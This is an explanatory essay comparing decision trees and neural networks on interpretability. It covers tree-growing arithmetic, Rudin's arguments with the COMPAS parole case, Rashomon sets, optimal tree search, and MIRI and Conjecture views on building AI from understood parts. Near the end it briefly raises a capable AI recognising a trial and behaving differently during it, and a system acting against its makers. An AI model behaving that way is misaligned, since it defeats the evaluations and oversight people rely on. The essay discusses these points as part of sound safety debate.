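# Decision trees versus neural networks: the debate over building AI that people can read

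## Decision trees, neural networks and two meanings of interpretable

Decision trees and neural networks are two kinds of machine-learning model, which are programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to a case and gives the answer stored at the end of the path, so a person can check a small one by hand. A neural network calculates its answer by multiplying and adding, using numbers set during training, and large networks have billions of these numbers. Researchers disagree about how to build capable AI. Some want models whose whole reasoning a person can follow, with the decision tree as the standard example. Others hold that only large networks reach high ability, and that researchers should work on explaining them after training. The choice already affects people. *Stop Explaining Black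 Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites prisoners wrongly denied parole and a pollution model that rated dangerous air as safe to breathe. Chatbots and other general-purpose systems are neural networks, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* their inner workings "remain poorly understood".

### Growing a tree by hand

A lender might have a table of ten borrowers, five of whom defaulted. Each person has one row, and the columns show income, debts and whether the person ever missed a payment. Researchers call data in this form, with columns that already mean something, tabular data.

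To grow a tree, the algorithm first searches for the question that best separates the defaulters from the rest. "Missed a payment?" puts four people in one group, all of whom defaulted, and six in the other, one of whom defaulted. Scoring the question requires a measure of how mixed each group is, usually Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each class. It equals the chance that two people drawn at random from the group, with the first put back before the second draw, have different outcomes.

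- All ten people: 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5
- The four who missed a payment: 1 − (1² + 0²) = 0
- The six who did not: 1 − ((1/6)² + (5/6)²) = 0.278
- Average after the split, weighted by group size: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167

The question cuts the impurity from 0.5 to 0.167. Suppose another question, "Income below 30,000?", makes two groups of five, with three defaulters in one and two in the other. Each group then has an impurity of 0.48, so this question barely reduces the impurity. A tree-growing program tries every column and every useful threshold in this way, keeps the question that reduces impurity the most, and then repeats the process inside each of the two groups.

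The group of four needs no more questions. It becomes a leaf, an end point of the tree where the answer is stored. If the one defaulter among the other six is also the only one of them whose debts exceed half of income, one further question finishes the job:

```
Missed a payment?
  yes: default
  no:  Debts above half of income?
         yes: default
         no:  repay
```

The best-known program of this type is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, which dates from 1984. Its method is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that looks best at each point and never revisits the choice. It can therefore miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose borrowers default if they changed job or changed address, but not if they did both (because they moved for a better job) or neither. With equal numbers of all four types, half of the borrowers default. After a split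 on "changed job?", half of each group still defaults, so the impurity stays at 0.5, and the same is true for "changed address?". Asked one after the other, the two questions sort everyone perfectly, but neither lowers the impurity by itself, so a greedy method will instead choose any irrelevant column that happens to lower it a little.

*Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the widely used software library scikit-learn, lists this pattern (known as XOR) among those that trees have trouble learning. It also explains that programs build trees greedily because finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every data set. Newer algorithms do, however, search directly for the best small tree.

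The second question in the loan tree is based on a single person and may reflect only chance, an error that statisticians call overfitting. One remedy is to penalize larger trees. CART's pruning rule adds a penalty, α, to the tree's error rate for every leaf, so the setting that limits overfitting also determines how much a person has to read. Without its second question, the loan tree gets one person in ten wrong and has two leaves, for a total of 0.1 + 2α. With the question, it makes no errors and has three leaves, for a total of 3α. The rule therefore keeps the question only if α is below 0.1.

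### Why a thousand trees are not readable

Greedy trees are unstable. Breiman (2001), one of CART's inventors, reported in *Statistical Modeling* that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. The usual solution is to combine many trees in a tree ensemble. In a random forest, each tree is grown with some randomness in the data or the columns available, and the trees vote. Boosted trees are grown one after another, each built mainly to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and their outputs are added up.

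A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On a letter-recognition task in Breiman's comparison, a single tree misread 12.4% of the test cases and a forest misread 3.4%. On a diabetes data set, using a forest lowered the error rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

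The F may seem harsh, since a forest is made entirely of trees. But a loan applicant takes a different path through each of several hundred trees, and the decision is the total. No one path contains the reason. A small rise in income might change the answer in eighty trees, upwards in some and downwards in others, and the only way to learn the net effect is to run them all. Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, counted the questions in models trained on the same data:

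| Data set | One tree | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 6 | 430 | 720 |
| Heart disease | 14 | 790 | 4,800 |
| Dry beans | 100 | 13,000 | 67,000 |
| Handwritten digits | 320 | 8,500 | 38,000 |

The heart disease data cover 303 patients, so the forest contains about sixteen questions per patient. The bottom row also shows a problem for the other side of the debate, because hardly anyone could hold a single tree with 320 questions in mind, even though it is still a decision tree.

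### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most popular such function, according to the review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

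Two units are enough to classify the borrowers that the greedy tree failed to classify. Let *job* be 1 if the person changed job and 0 otherwise, and let *address* be 1 if the person changed address and 0 otherwise.

- Unit A = max(0, job + address)
- Unit B = max(0, job + address − 1)
- Score = A − 2B

A person who changed neither gets A = 0 and B = 0, for a score of 0. A person who changed exactly one gets A = 1 and B = 0, for a score of 1, which means default. A person who changed both gets A = 2 and B = 1, for a score of 0.

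A person who knew the answer chose these weights, but a real network learns them through training, usually by gradient descent. If the weight on B started at −1 instead of −2, the borrower who changed both would score 2 − 1 = 1, when the right score is 0. The error, defined as half the squared difference, would be 0.5. The slope of that error with respect to the weight on B is 1, so lowering the weight lowers the error. Each step lowers the weight by a tenth of the current slope. The first step brings the weight to −1.1, the score to 0.9 and the error to 0.405. After twenty steps, the weight is −1.88. The other borrowers don't affect this weight, because B is zero for all of them.

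A larger network does this for every weight at once. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how to compute all the slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, with the chain rule. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters. The loan network has nine, counting the biases that are zero. The procedure favours weights that lower the error, whether or not they mean anything to a person.

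Sometimes the result is intelligible anyway. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units (units between input and output) to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, and afterwards they could see from the weights exactly how the network worked. Inputs at mirrored positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical row summed to zero, both hidden units stayed off, and the output came on. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows a different total, so only its mirror image could cancel it.

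A language model is a neural network trained on a simpler task, predicting the next word of a text, at a much larger scale. The software turns the text into numbers, the network computes a score for every word (or piece of a word) that could follow, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the word that did follow scores higher. To write, the program picks a high-scoring word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the models work out their own strategies during training. It writes that these strategies lie in the billions of computations behind every word and "arrive inscrutable to us", the developers.

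### Where the knowledge sits

The loan tree represents the link between missed payments and default in one place, its first question, which is written in words. If the lender discovers that the payment records are unreliable, someone can find that question and remove it. In a network, the same link would be spread across unlabeled weights, each of which would probably help represent other facts too.

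Much of a network's power also comes from this lack of names. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a second network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to produce the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the data marked anyone's nationality or generation. The researchers shrank every weight slightly at each training step so that only the useful ones stayed large, which made the weights easier to read. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. Of the six hidden units the researchers inspected, one mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network had learned these categories without being given them, and people named them afterwards.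 LeCun and colleagues describe the same process with photographs, where early layers typically detect edges, later layers detect arrangements of edges, and still later layers detect parts of objects.

A tree cannot make its own categories this way. It tests the columns it is given, so its tests are only as meaningful as those columns. One of Breiman's data sets consisted of handwritten ZIP code digits, each recorded as 256 grey levels. Each test in a tree grown on this data checks whether one dot is darker than some threshold. Anybody can follow that test, but its result explains almost nothing about why the digit is a 7. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, states explicitly that the individual parts of a model can make sense only if the inputs do. People admire the loan tree because it is small and its columns are meaningful.

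### Built in, or explained afterwards

There are two ways to explain why a model gave its answer. A model is inherently interpretable if its makers designed it so that the explanation is part of the computation. In the loan tree, for example, the path an applicant takes both determines the decision and explains it. A post-hoc explanation of a model's behaviour comes from a separate method applied after training. One common method fits a simple model, such as a small tree, to imitate the complicated model's answers. Others estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, or examine the network's internal workings, as Rumelhart and colleagues did.

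The difference matters because a post-hoc explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model computes. Suppose a lender's network uses only income and debts, both of which vary by neighbourhood. A small tree fitted to imitate the network might split on postcode and match its decisions nineteen times out of twenty. The tree would then give postcode as the reason for a refusal, even though the network does not use postcodes. Rudin regards this as the central weakness of explaining opaque models, and argues for models that provide their own explanations. Breiman had given the opposite advice: "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". Most practice has followed Breiman. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes this to a widespread assumption that accuracy and interpretability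 must trade off against each other.

Still, a post-hoc explanation can be faithful. The one for the symmetry network, for example, is complete and correct. Whether a similar explanation is possible for a network with billions of weights is a separate and much harder question.

Reading a whole model (global interpretation) is also different from explaining one prediction (local interpretation). A decision tree with ten levels of questions and every branch filled has 1,024 leaves, but each applicant answers only ten questions. Those ten answers fully and accurately explain why the bank refused her. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree treats some group badly would have to go through the other 1,023 leaves as well.

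### One word for a small tree and a huge network

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "interpretable". Lipton complained in 2016 that it covered several distinct ideas, and pointed out that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. The 320-question digit tree and the symmetry network are examples. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", and its own test of whether a person could work through an entire model required a limit on the depth of the trees. Fields also disagree about what it means to explain a model. Rudin uses the term for building a second model that imitates the first, while *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses it for connecting a model to what physicists already know,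 and considers this a higher achievement than interpreting the model.

The meaning of "inherently interpretable" has broadened in the same way. In April 2026, *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* used the term for models simple enough for people to simulate their behaviour. In August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applied it to language models with billions of parameters. The paper argues that ordinary training produces no variables that are both meaningful to people and tied to the prediction, so the designer has to build them in. One way is to add a concept bottleneck, a layer that computes scores for named concepts, and to make the model predict from those scores.

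Both uses of "interpretable" are defensible, but they describe different properties. A ten-leaf tree is a readable model because a person can follow its whole computation, from the columns to the answer. With a bottleneck network, a person can see which named concepts contributed to the prediction and how much each one counted, but billions of unnamed weights still compute the concept scores.

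## The case for models a person can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2018 that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions, such as who gets parole or a loan, when a readable model would predict equally well. She argues that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not make it trustworthy, and that an equally accurate readable model exists for most such decisions, though finding it may take a lot of work. She uses the term "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to follow and for models whose owners keep them secret. These problems need different remedies, because publishing a secret formula does not make it simpler.

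### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the explanation always matched the original, a lender could make decisions with it and discard the original. A lender who still needs the original must therefore have an explanation that sometimes differs from it. An explanation that agrees with the original on 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

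An imitation can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the tree that split on postcode. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts and parole boards use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history vary with race in the data, so a formula that used them in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed could have produced the same result. People outside the company could not read the formula to find out.

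The argument is sound for explanations that imitate the whole network, but some explanations describe only one aspect of what it does. The statement "This network never uses postcodes" can be entirely true of a network with a billion weights, and a regulator would find it useful even though it could not replace the network. Rudin also objects that partial explanations often leave out too much. For example, a map of the parts of a photograph that affected a network's answer does not show what the network did with them. Only experiments can show whether partial explanations of large networks can be both true and informative enough to rely on.

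### The parole case of Glenn Rodríguez

When Rudin writes of wrongly denied parole, one of the people she has in mind is Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose story the lawyer Rebecca Wexler told in Washington Monthly. Rodríguez was 16 when police arrested him for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but in July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

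The official who filled in Rodríguez's assessment had answered yes to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?", when the answer should have been no. Rodríguez spotted the error but could not calculate its effect, because Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. So he compared results with other prisoners and found one whose answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when an evaluator changed only that answer. A prison official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. He returned to the parole board in January 2017 with the old score, and this time he was granted parole. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), Wexler argued that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he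 had been able to examine the calculation.

Rodríguez's case is strong evidence against secret models but weaker evidence against complex ones. Rudin herself thinks COMPAS is probably not very complicated, and that people could interpret it if the company published it. If COMPAS had been a huge but public neural network, Rodríguez could have asked someone to run it twice, once with each answer to question 19, and shown the board the difference.

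Complexity also does harm by giving the people who fill in forms more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that she reports is about as accurate but has only three inputs, which lowers the chance of an error to 3%. The smaller model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can see that these rules ignore how serious the current crime was, and can allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this.

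### What builders learn from a model they can read

Rudin formed these views while working on New York City's power grid, where from 2007 her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included notes typed by dispatchers and cable data going back to the 1880s. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin recalled that she began with a black-box method and ended up suggesting repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power engineers could see what the models relied on and pointed out mistakes in both the models and the data. Correcting the data helped much more than changing the algorithm, since algorithms run on the same version of the data differed by at most 1%.

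This is one project, described by the person who ran it, and corrected data would presumably have helped the complicated models too. The readable models helped by making the errors easy to find. Explanations produced afterwards can sometimes do the same. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's illness. She concedes that even an explanation produced afterwards would have exposed the problem.

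### Why a simple and accurate model often exists

A hospital would have little reason to switch to readable models if they made more mistakes. Rudin replies using the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. If the best model is wrong in 27% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model of that kind that is wrong in up to 28% of cases. The name comes from Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" to describe the existence of many different models with about the same error, after the film *Rashomon*, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

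The basic argument is that a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with a random draw. Suppose that of 100,000 possible models, 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple ones are a random sample, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. Getting the chance that low takes 104 simple models if 5% of all the models are good, and 5,156 if only 0.1% are.

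Real Rashomon sets are far smaller than 1% of the possible models. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite about 10⁻³⁷ percent for sets that count as large. At that size, a random draw would have to include roughly 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to contain a good one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random draw is artificial, and they give another argument that doesn't rely on it.

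Possible models can be treated as points in a space, where the distance between two models measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a short distance, δ. If the Rashomon set can hold ten non-overlapping balls of radius δ, the model at the centre of each ball has a simple neighbour inside the same ball. The set therefore contains at least ten simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best. A larger set can hold more balls and therefore more simple models.

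The case then depends on whether simple models really do come that close. In support, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that tree may be far too large to read, so the equivalence does not establish that a readable tree comes close. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest an indirect test, which also appears in the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), in which the analyst trains several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

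### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Rudin and her colleagues expect large Rashomon sets where outcomes are noisy, meaning that chance affects them. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one loses a job and defaults. No model can distinguish between them using only those records.

Random noise in outcomes narrows the gap between models' error rates. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 10% of cases and a simple one in 12%, and then 20% of the outcomes are reversed at random. A model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right before and the outcome changed. The expected error rates become 26% and 27.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

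- Complex model: 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%
- Simple model: 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 27.2%

The gap between the two models has shrunk from 2 points to 1.2, so if the margin for the Rashomon set is 1.5 points, the simple model now falls inside the set. Noise also makes each model's error harder to measure. On a sample of 1,000 people, an estimate of the complex model's error rate is typically off by 1.4 points, up from about 0.9, which is more than the gap between the models.

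*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts then tend to move to simpler models. Because the results vary more from sample to sample, a complex model that fits its training data well is more likely to do badly on new cases. A competent analyst notices this by testing on data held back from training, and switches to a simpler kind of model, such as a shallower tree. A larger fraction of these simpler models are good, because adding a level of questions creates many more bad trees than good ones.

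The experiments mostly fit this account. On four data sets, the best depth for a CART tree fell as the researchers added noise. On 14 data sets, the share of good trees fell as the permitted depth rose from one level to seven. When the researchers reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets, the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments, and that they lack tight theoretical bounds.

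More data can cancel the effect. In their bound on how much worse a model does on new cases than in training, the part that depends on noise is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the model's errors and n is the number of training examples. In the calculation above, noise raises the complex model's variance from 0.09 to 0.19, so about twice as many examples would return this part of the bound to its original value. A bank with ten million records may therefore justify a more complex model than a hospital with 500 patients can, even if their data are equally noisy.

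### Finding the best small tree

Knowing that a good small tree probably exists is of little use without a way to find it. Breiman gave decision trees a B for prediction, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that he was grading CART, one method of building them. Because CART is greedy, it may miss a better tree that starts with a different question. Rudin says greedy methods can use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

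Like CART's pruning rule, newer programs score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, but they look for the lowest score among all possible trees up to a chosen depth. A penalty of 0.01 means the user would give up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove a leaf.

- Tree with 4 leaves and 30% error: 0.30 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.34
- Tree with 12 leaves and 27% error: 0.27 + 12 × 0.01 = 0.39

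The smaller tree scores better overall, although it makes more mistakes on the training data. With any penalty below 0.00375, the larger tree would score better. Only a test on new cases can show whether the smaller tree is really less accurate.

With 20 yes-or-no columns and four levels of questions, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 250 years to check them all. Branch-and-bound search avoids most of this work by discarding huge groups of trees at once. Suppose the best score so far is 0.34, and the program is considering an unfinished tree with three final leaves and one open branch. The three leaves together misclassify 31% of all the people in the data. The open branch will add at least one more leaf, so the finished tree will have at least four leaves and a score of at least 0.31 + 0.04 = 0.35. That is worse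 than 0.34, so the program can discard every possible way of finishing the tree without checking them.

The penalty allows other shortcuts. A tree with 34 leaves scores at least 0.34 even if it makes no mistakes, so the program never has to consider trees that large. It also never has to split a leaf that misclassifies less than 1% of the people, because the extra leaf would add more to the score than fixing those errors could remove. The program can also work out the best subtree for a group once and reuse it, because "missed a payment, then high debts" selects the same people as "high debts, then missed a payment".

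Because the search scores whole trees, it finds the tree that CART missed for the borrowers who had changed job or address. That tree has four leaves, splits on both questions and makes no errors. It scores 0.04, while a single leaf scores 0.51.

OSDT (2019) and its successor GOSDT (2020) search for the best tree in this way. Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for a credit data set. The SPLIT family of programs (2025) gives up some of the guarantee to run faster. One of them, LicketySPLIT, tries every possible first question and uses a quick greedy method to finish each tree. It keeps the question that leads to the best result, then does the same one level down.

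The latest programs search for the whole Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) introduced an exact method. PRAXIS, the 2026 program by Heile and colleagues, is approximate and much faster. It sets a limit, for example 3% above the best score, which would admit trees scoring up to 0.35 if the best scored 0.34. For each possible question, it uses a fast method based on LicketySPLIT to estimate the score of the subtree on each side, and it drops the question if the two estimates add up to more than the limit. An estimate can be too high, so PRAXIS may miss some good trees. Where the researchers had a complete list to compare with, it found more than 98% of the trees on average.

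| Data set | Rows | Yes-or-no columns | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 96 | 18 hours | 6 minutes |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | 40 minutes |

These times are for trees with up to five levels of questions, on data the researchers had first converted into yes-or-no columns. PRAXIS is also good at finding the single best tree. On a data set about news articles, it took under three minutes, while STreeD, an exact solver, took more than twenty hours and GOSDT ran out of memory. So computing time is no longer much of an argument against optimal trees for ordinary tables of data, although a few data sets still take a long time.

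### Choosing among equally good trees

A full list of good trees, called a Rashomon set, lets people choose one for reasons other than accuracy. Rudin and colleagues write that "understandable models have understandable flaws", and that users rarely accept the first readable model they see. A doctor might object that a tree predicts lower risk for sicker patients. With a program that returns only one tree, the analyst must add a constraint and run the search again after every such objection. With the Rashomon set, the doctor can look through the existing trees for one without the flaw. The interactive tool TimberTrek has displayed 1,365 good trees for a reoffending dataset. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a way to check a decision against the near-optimal trees without listing them.

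Rudin sees an advantage in the instability that Breiman complained about, because it suggests that experts have many equally accurate trees to choose from.

Two equally accurate trees can give different decisions on the same applicant, so a refusal may depend on which tree the lender happened to pick. Models can also rely on different information. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled the column in the credit data that recorded how much of their revolving credit people were using, the prediction loss of one common type of model rose by 23%, while another that performed about equally well was unaffected. A readable tree shows the applicant the true reason it refused her, but not whether that reason is a real cause of default or whether another good model would have refused her too. Rudin accepts this, and recommends separate methods for investigating causes.

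### Where Rudin accepts opaque models

For certain high-stakes decisions only, Rudin suggests banning black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the ban could drive companies away from useful work if governments applied it too broadly. She also concedes that interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them.

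Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that black boxes are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising or labelling photographs of dogs. She also accepts them where a person can check and correct the output, such as an outline of the organs in a medical scan.

Rudin's claim about accuracy has limits too. In her 2025 essay, she separates noisy problems from those where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in the second group and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both, but writes that such networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. For images, she does not propose trees that test individual pixels. Colleagues of hers have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. They identify a sparrow, for instance, by how closely its head and throat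 resemble those of known sparrows. These networks are inherently interpretable, but a person could not follow their whole computation.

Language probably does not belong in the group without noise, because language models learn by predicting the next word, and the same opening words can continue in many ways. Yet large networks are much better at this than any model small enough to read. This does not contradict the Rashomon argument, which also depends on simple models coming close to complex ones, and nobody has found a readable model that comes close to a large network on language. But it does mean that noise alone does not guarantee a good enough readable model. Whether the data come in columns that already mean something, a condition from Rudin's original paper, seems to matter at least as much. Rudin told AIhub that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable,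 because "we don't know ...".

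## The case for building general AI from understood parts

Rudin's argument concerns decisions such as loans and parole, for which a readable model often exists. Other critics worry about general AI, meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They argue that nobody should make such a system by training a huge network, because nobody could check what it was trying to achieve or predict what it would do. The harm could be far worse than wrongly refused loans, because a system more capable than its makers might act against them, and they might have no chance to correct it.

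### What Yudkowsky wanted instead of "giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has complained for years that developers build AI out of "giant inscrutable matrices", the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) took this as a call for more readable machine learning. But Yudkowsky has explained what he rejects much more clearly than what he would build.

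Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical theory of reasoning. In an interview with John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he described Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change a belief, as "a kind of Second Law of Thermodynamics for cognition". In a 2008 post, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, he wrote that the rule-based programs of earlier decades would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He was just as dismissive of neural networks. MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of the post summarizes his view that these are only two designs out of many.

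MIRI's work on "tiling agents", from 2013, gives a better idea of the alternative. The researchers considered an AI that designs its own successor and approves it only after proving that the successor will keep the same goal. The obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system that can handle arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that required such a proof for its successor's proof system could therefore approve only successors with weaker systems than its own, and each generation would be able to prove less. People might not have been able to read the final system under this plan, but they would have had a proof that it kept the original goal.

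Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares returned to the question in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, they reject both the whole current approach to AI and the rule-based AI of the 1950s to 1990s. They say other options exist, and that people could in principle build a safe superintelligence with better understanding and different formal tools, but they do not describe a design.

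*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to describe the standard that a general AI built from understood parts would have to meet. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it. The paper contrasts this with a small language model that answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. In a demonstration, the research lab Transluce investigated the mistake and found that some of the most active parts of the network had to do with dates, Bible verses and the 9/11 attacks. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial.

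### Securing a system by restricting how people build it

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked on the forum LessWrong what alternative Yudkowsky could have meant, since any system that knows enough about the world will contain too many facts for anyone to read. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, replied with an argument from computer security, though he wasn't sure Yudkowsky had the same argument in mind.

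Leahy argued that engineers make complex things secure by limiting how they build them. If they build something by any method that works and try to secure it later, they usually fail. A programmer who uses a strict language and good patterns can often prove important facts about the result. Proving anything about an unknown program downloaded as raw machine code is much harder. For example, a programmer can easily avoid putting a secret entrance for attackers into her own program, but would struggle to show that a stranger's program has none. Leahy thinks a network with 175 billion weights is more like the stranger's program.

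His example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and at the time of Leahy's comment nobody had proved it, despite enormous effort. If such a short rule is so hard to analyse, a huge network could easily contain calculations that nobody can analyse. Leahy would build AI only with methods that never produce such calculations.

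A reader objected that Leahy had overstated the example, because mathematicians have proved interesting things about it. For every large enough n, at least n^0.84 of the numbers up to n reach 1. When n is a trillion, that is about 12 billion numbers, or 1% of them. Leahy agreed and said he had meant only the conjecture itself. Another reader pointed out that computers have checked every starting number up to 2^71, which covers any number a program limited to 64-bit integers could start from.

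These corrections weaken the example but help the principle, because a limit on the size of the numbers turns an open problem into a solved one. A programmer can also limit the number of steps:

```
repeat at most 1,000 times:
    if n is 1: report success and stop
    if n is even: halve it
    otherwise: triple it and add 1
report failure and stop
```

This program always stops, whether or not the conjecture is true, but it may stop too early on a number that would have reached 1 later. A commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability* (2024), a plan for writing AI as ordinary code, recommended similar rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Those rules require programmers to give nearly every loop a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can confirm.

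People sometimes rely on things that nobody designed in detail. A comment on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups trained models with plant varieties and most drugs, rather than with bridges and the Linux operating system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepts that trained models are "grown more than they are built". Regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials, often without knowing exactly how the drugs work. Unlike a drug, however, a capable AI might recognise a trial and behave differently during it.

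Conjecture's roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, also complains that developers can only test a neural network's behaviour as a whole, whereas they can test each small part of an ordinary program separately. Leahy plans to use as much ordinary code as possible and keep the neural parts small and confined. He calls this an engineering compromise, intended for systems less powerful than general AI.

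### Understood modules around learned facts

In another design for general AI, the builders would write separate modules for learning, storing beliefs and choosing actions, and would understand how each one works. The system would still learn its facts from data, and the builders would accept that nobody will read them all.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The belief module estimates a 10% chance of breaking a vase on the short route. The goal module gives 10 points for delivering by the short route, 7 for delivering by the long one, and −50 for breaking a vase.

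- Short route: 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 5
- Long route: 7

The decision module chooses the option with the higher score, so the robot takes the long route. If the owner reduced the penalty to 20 points, the short route would score 8 and the robot would take it. The owner can find and change the penalty even if the 10% estimate comes from millions of numbers that nobody can read. A language model doesn't store its goals separately, because training shapes both its knowledge and its way of choosing in the same weights.

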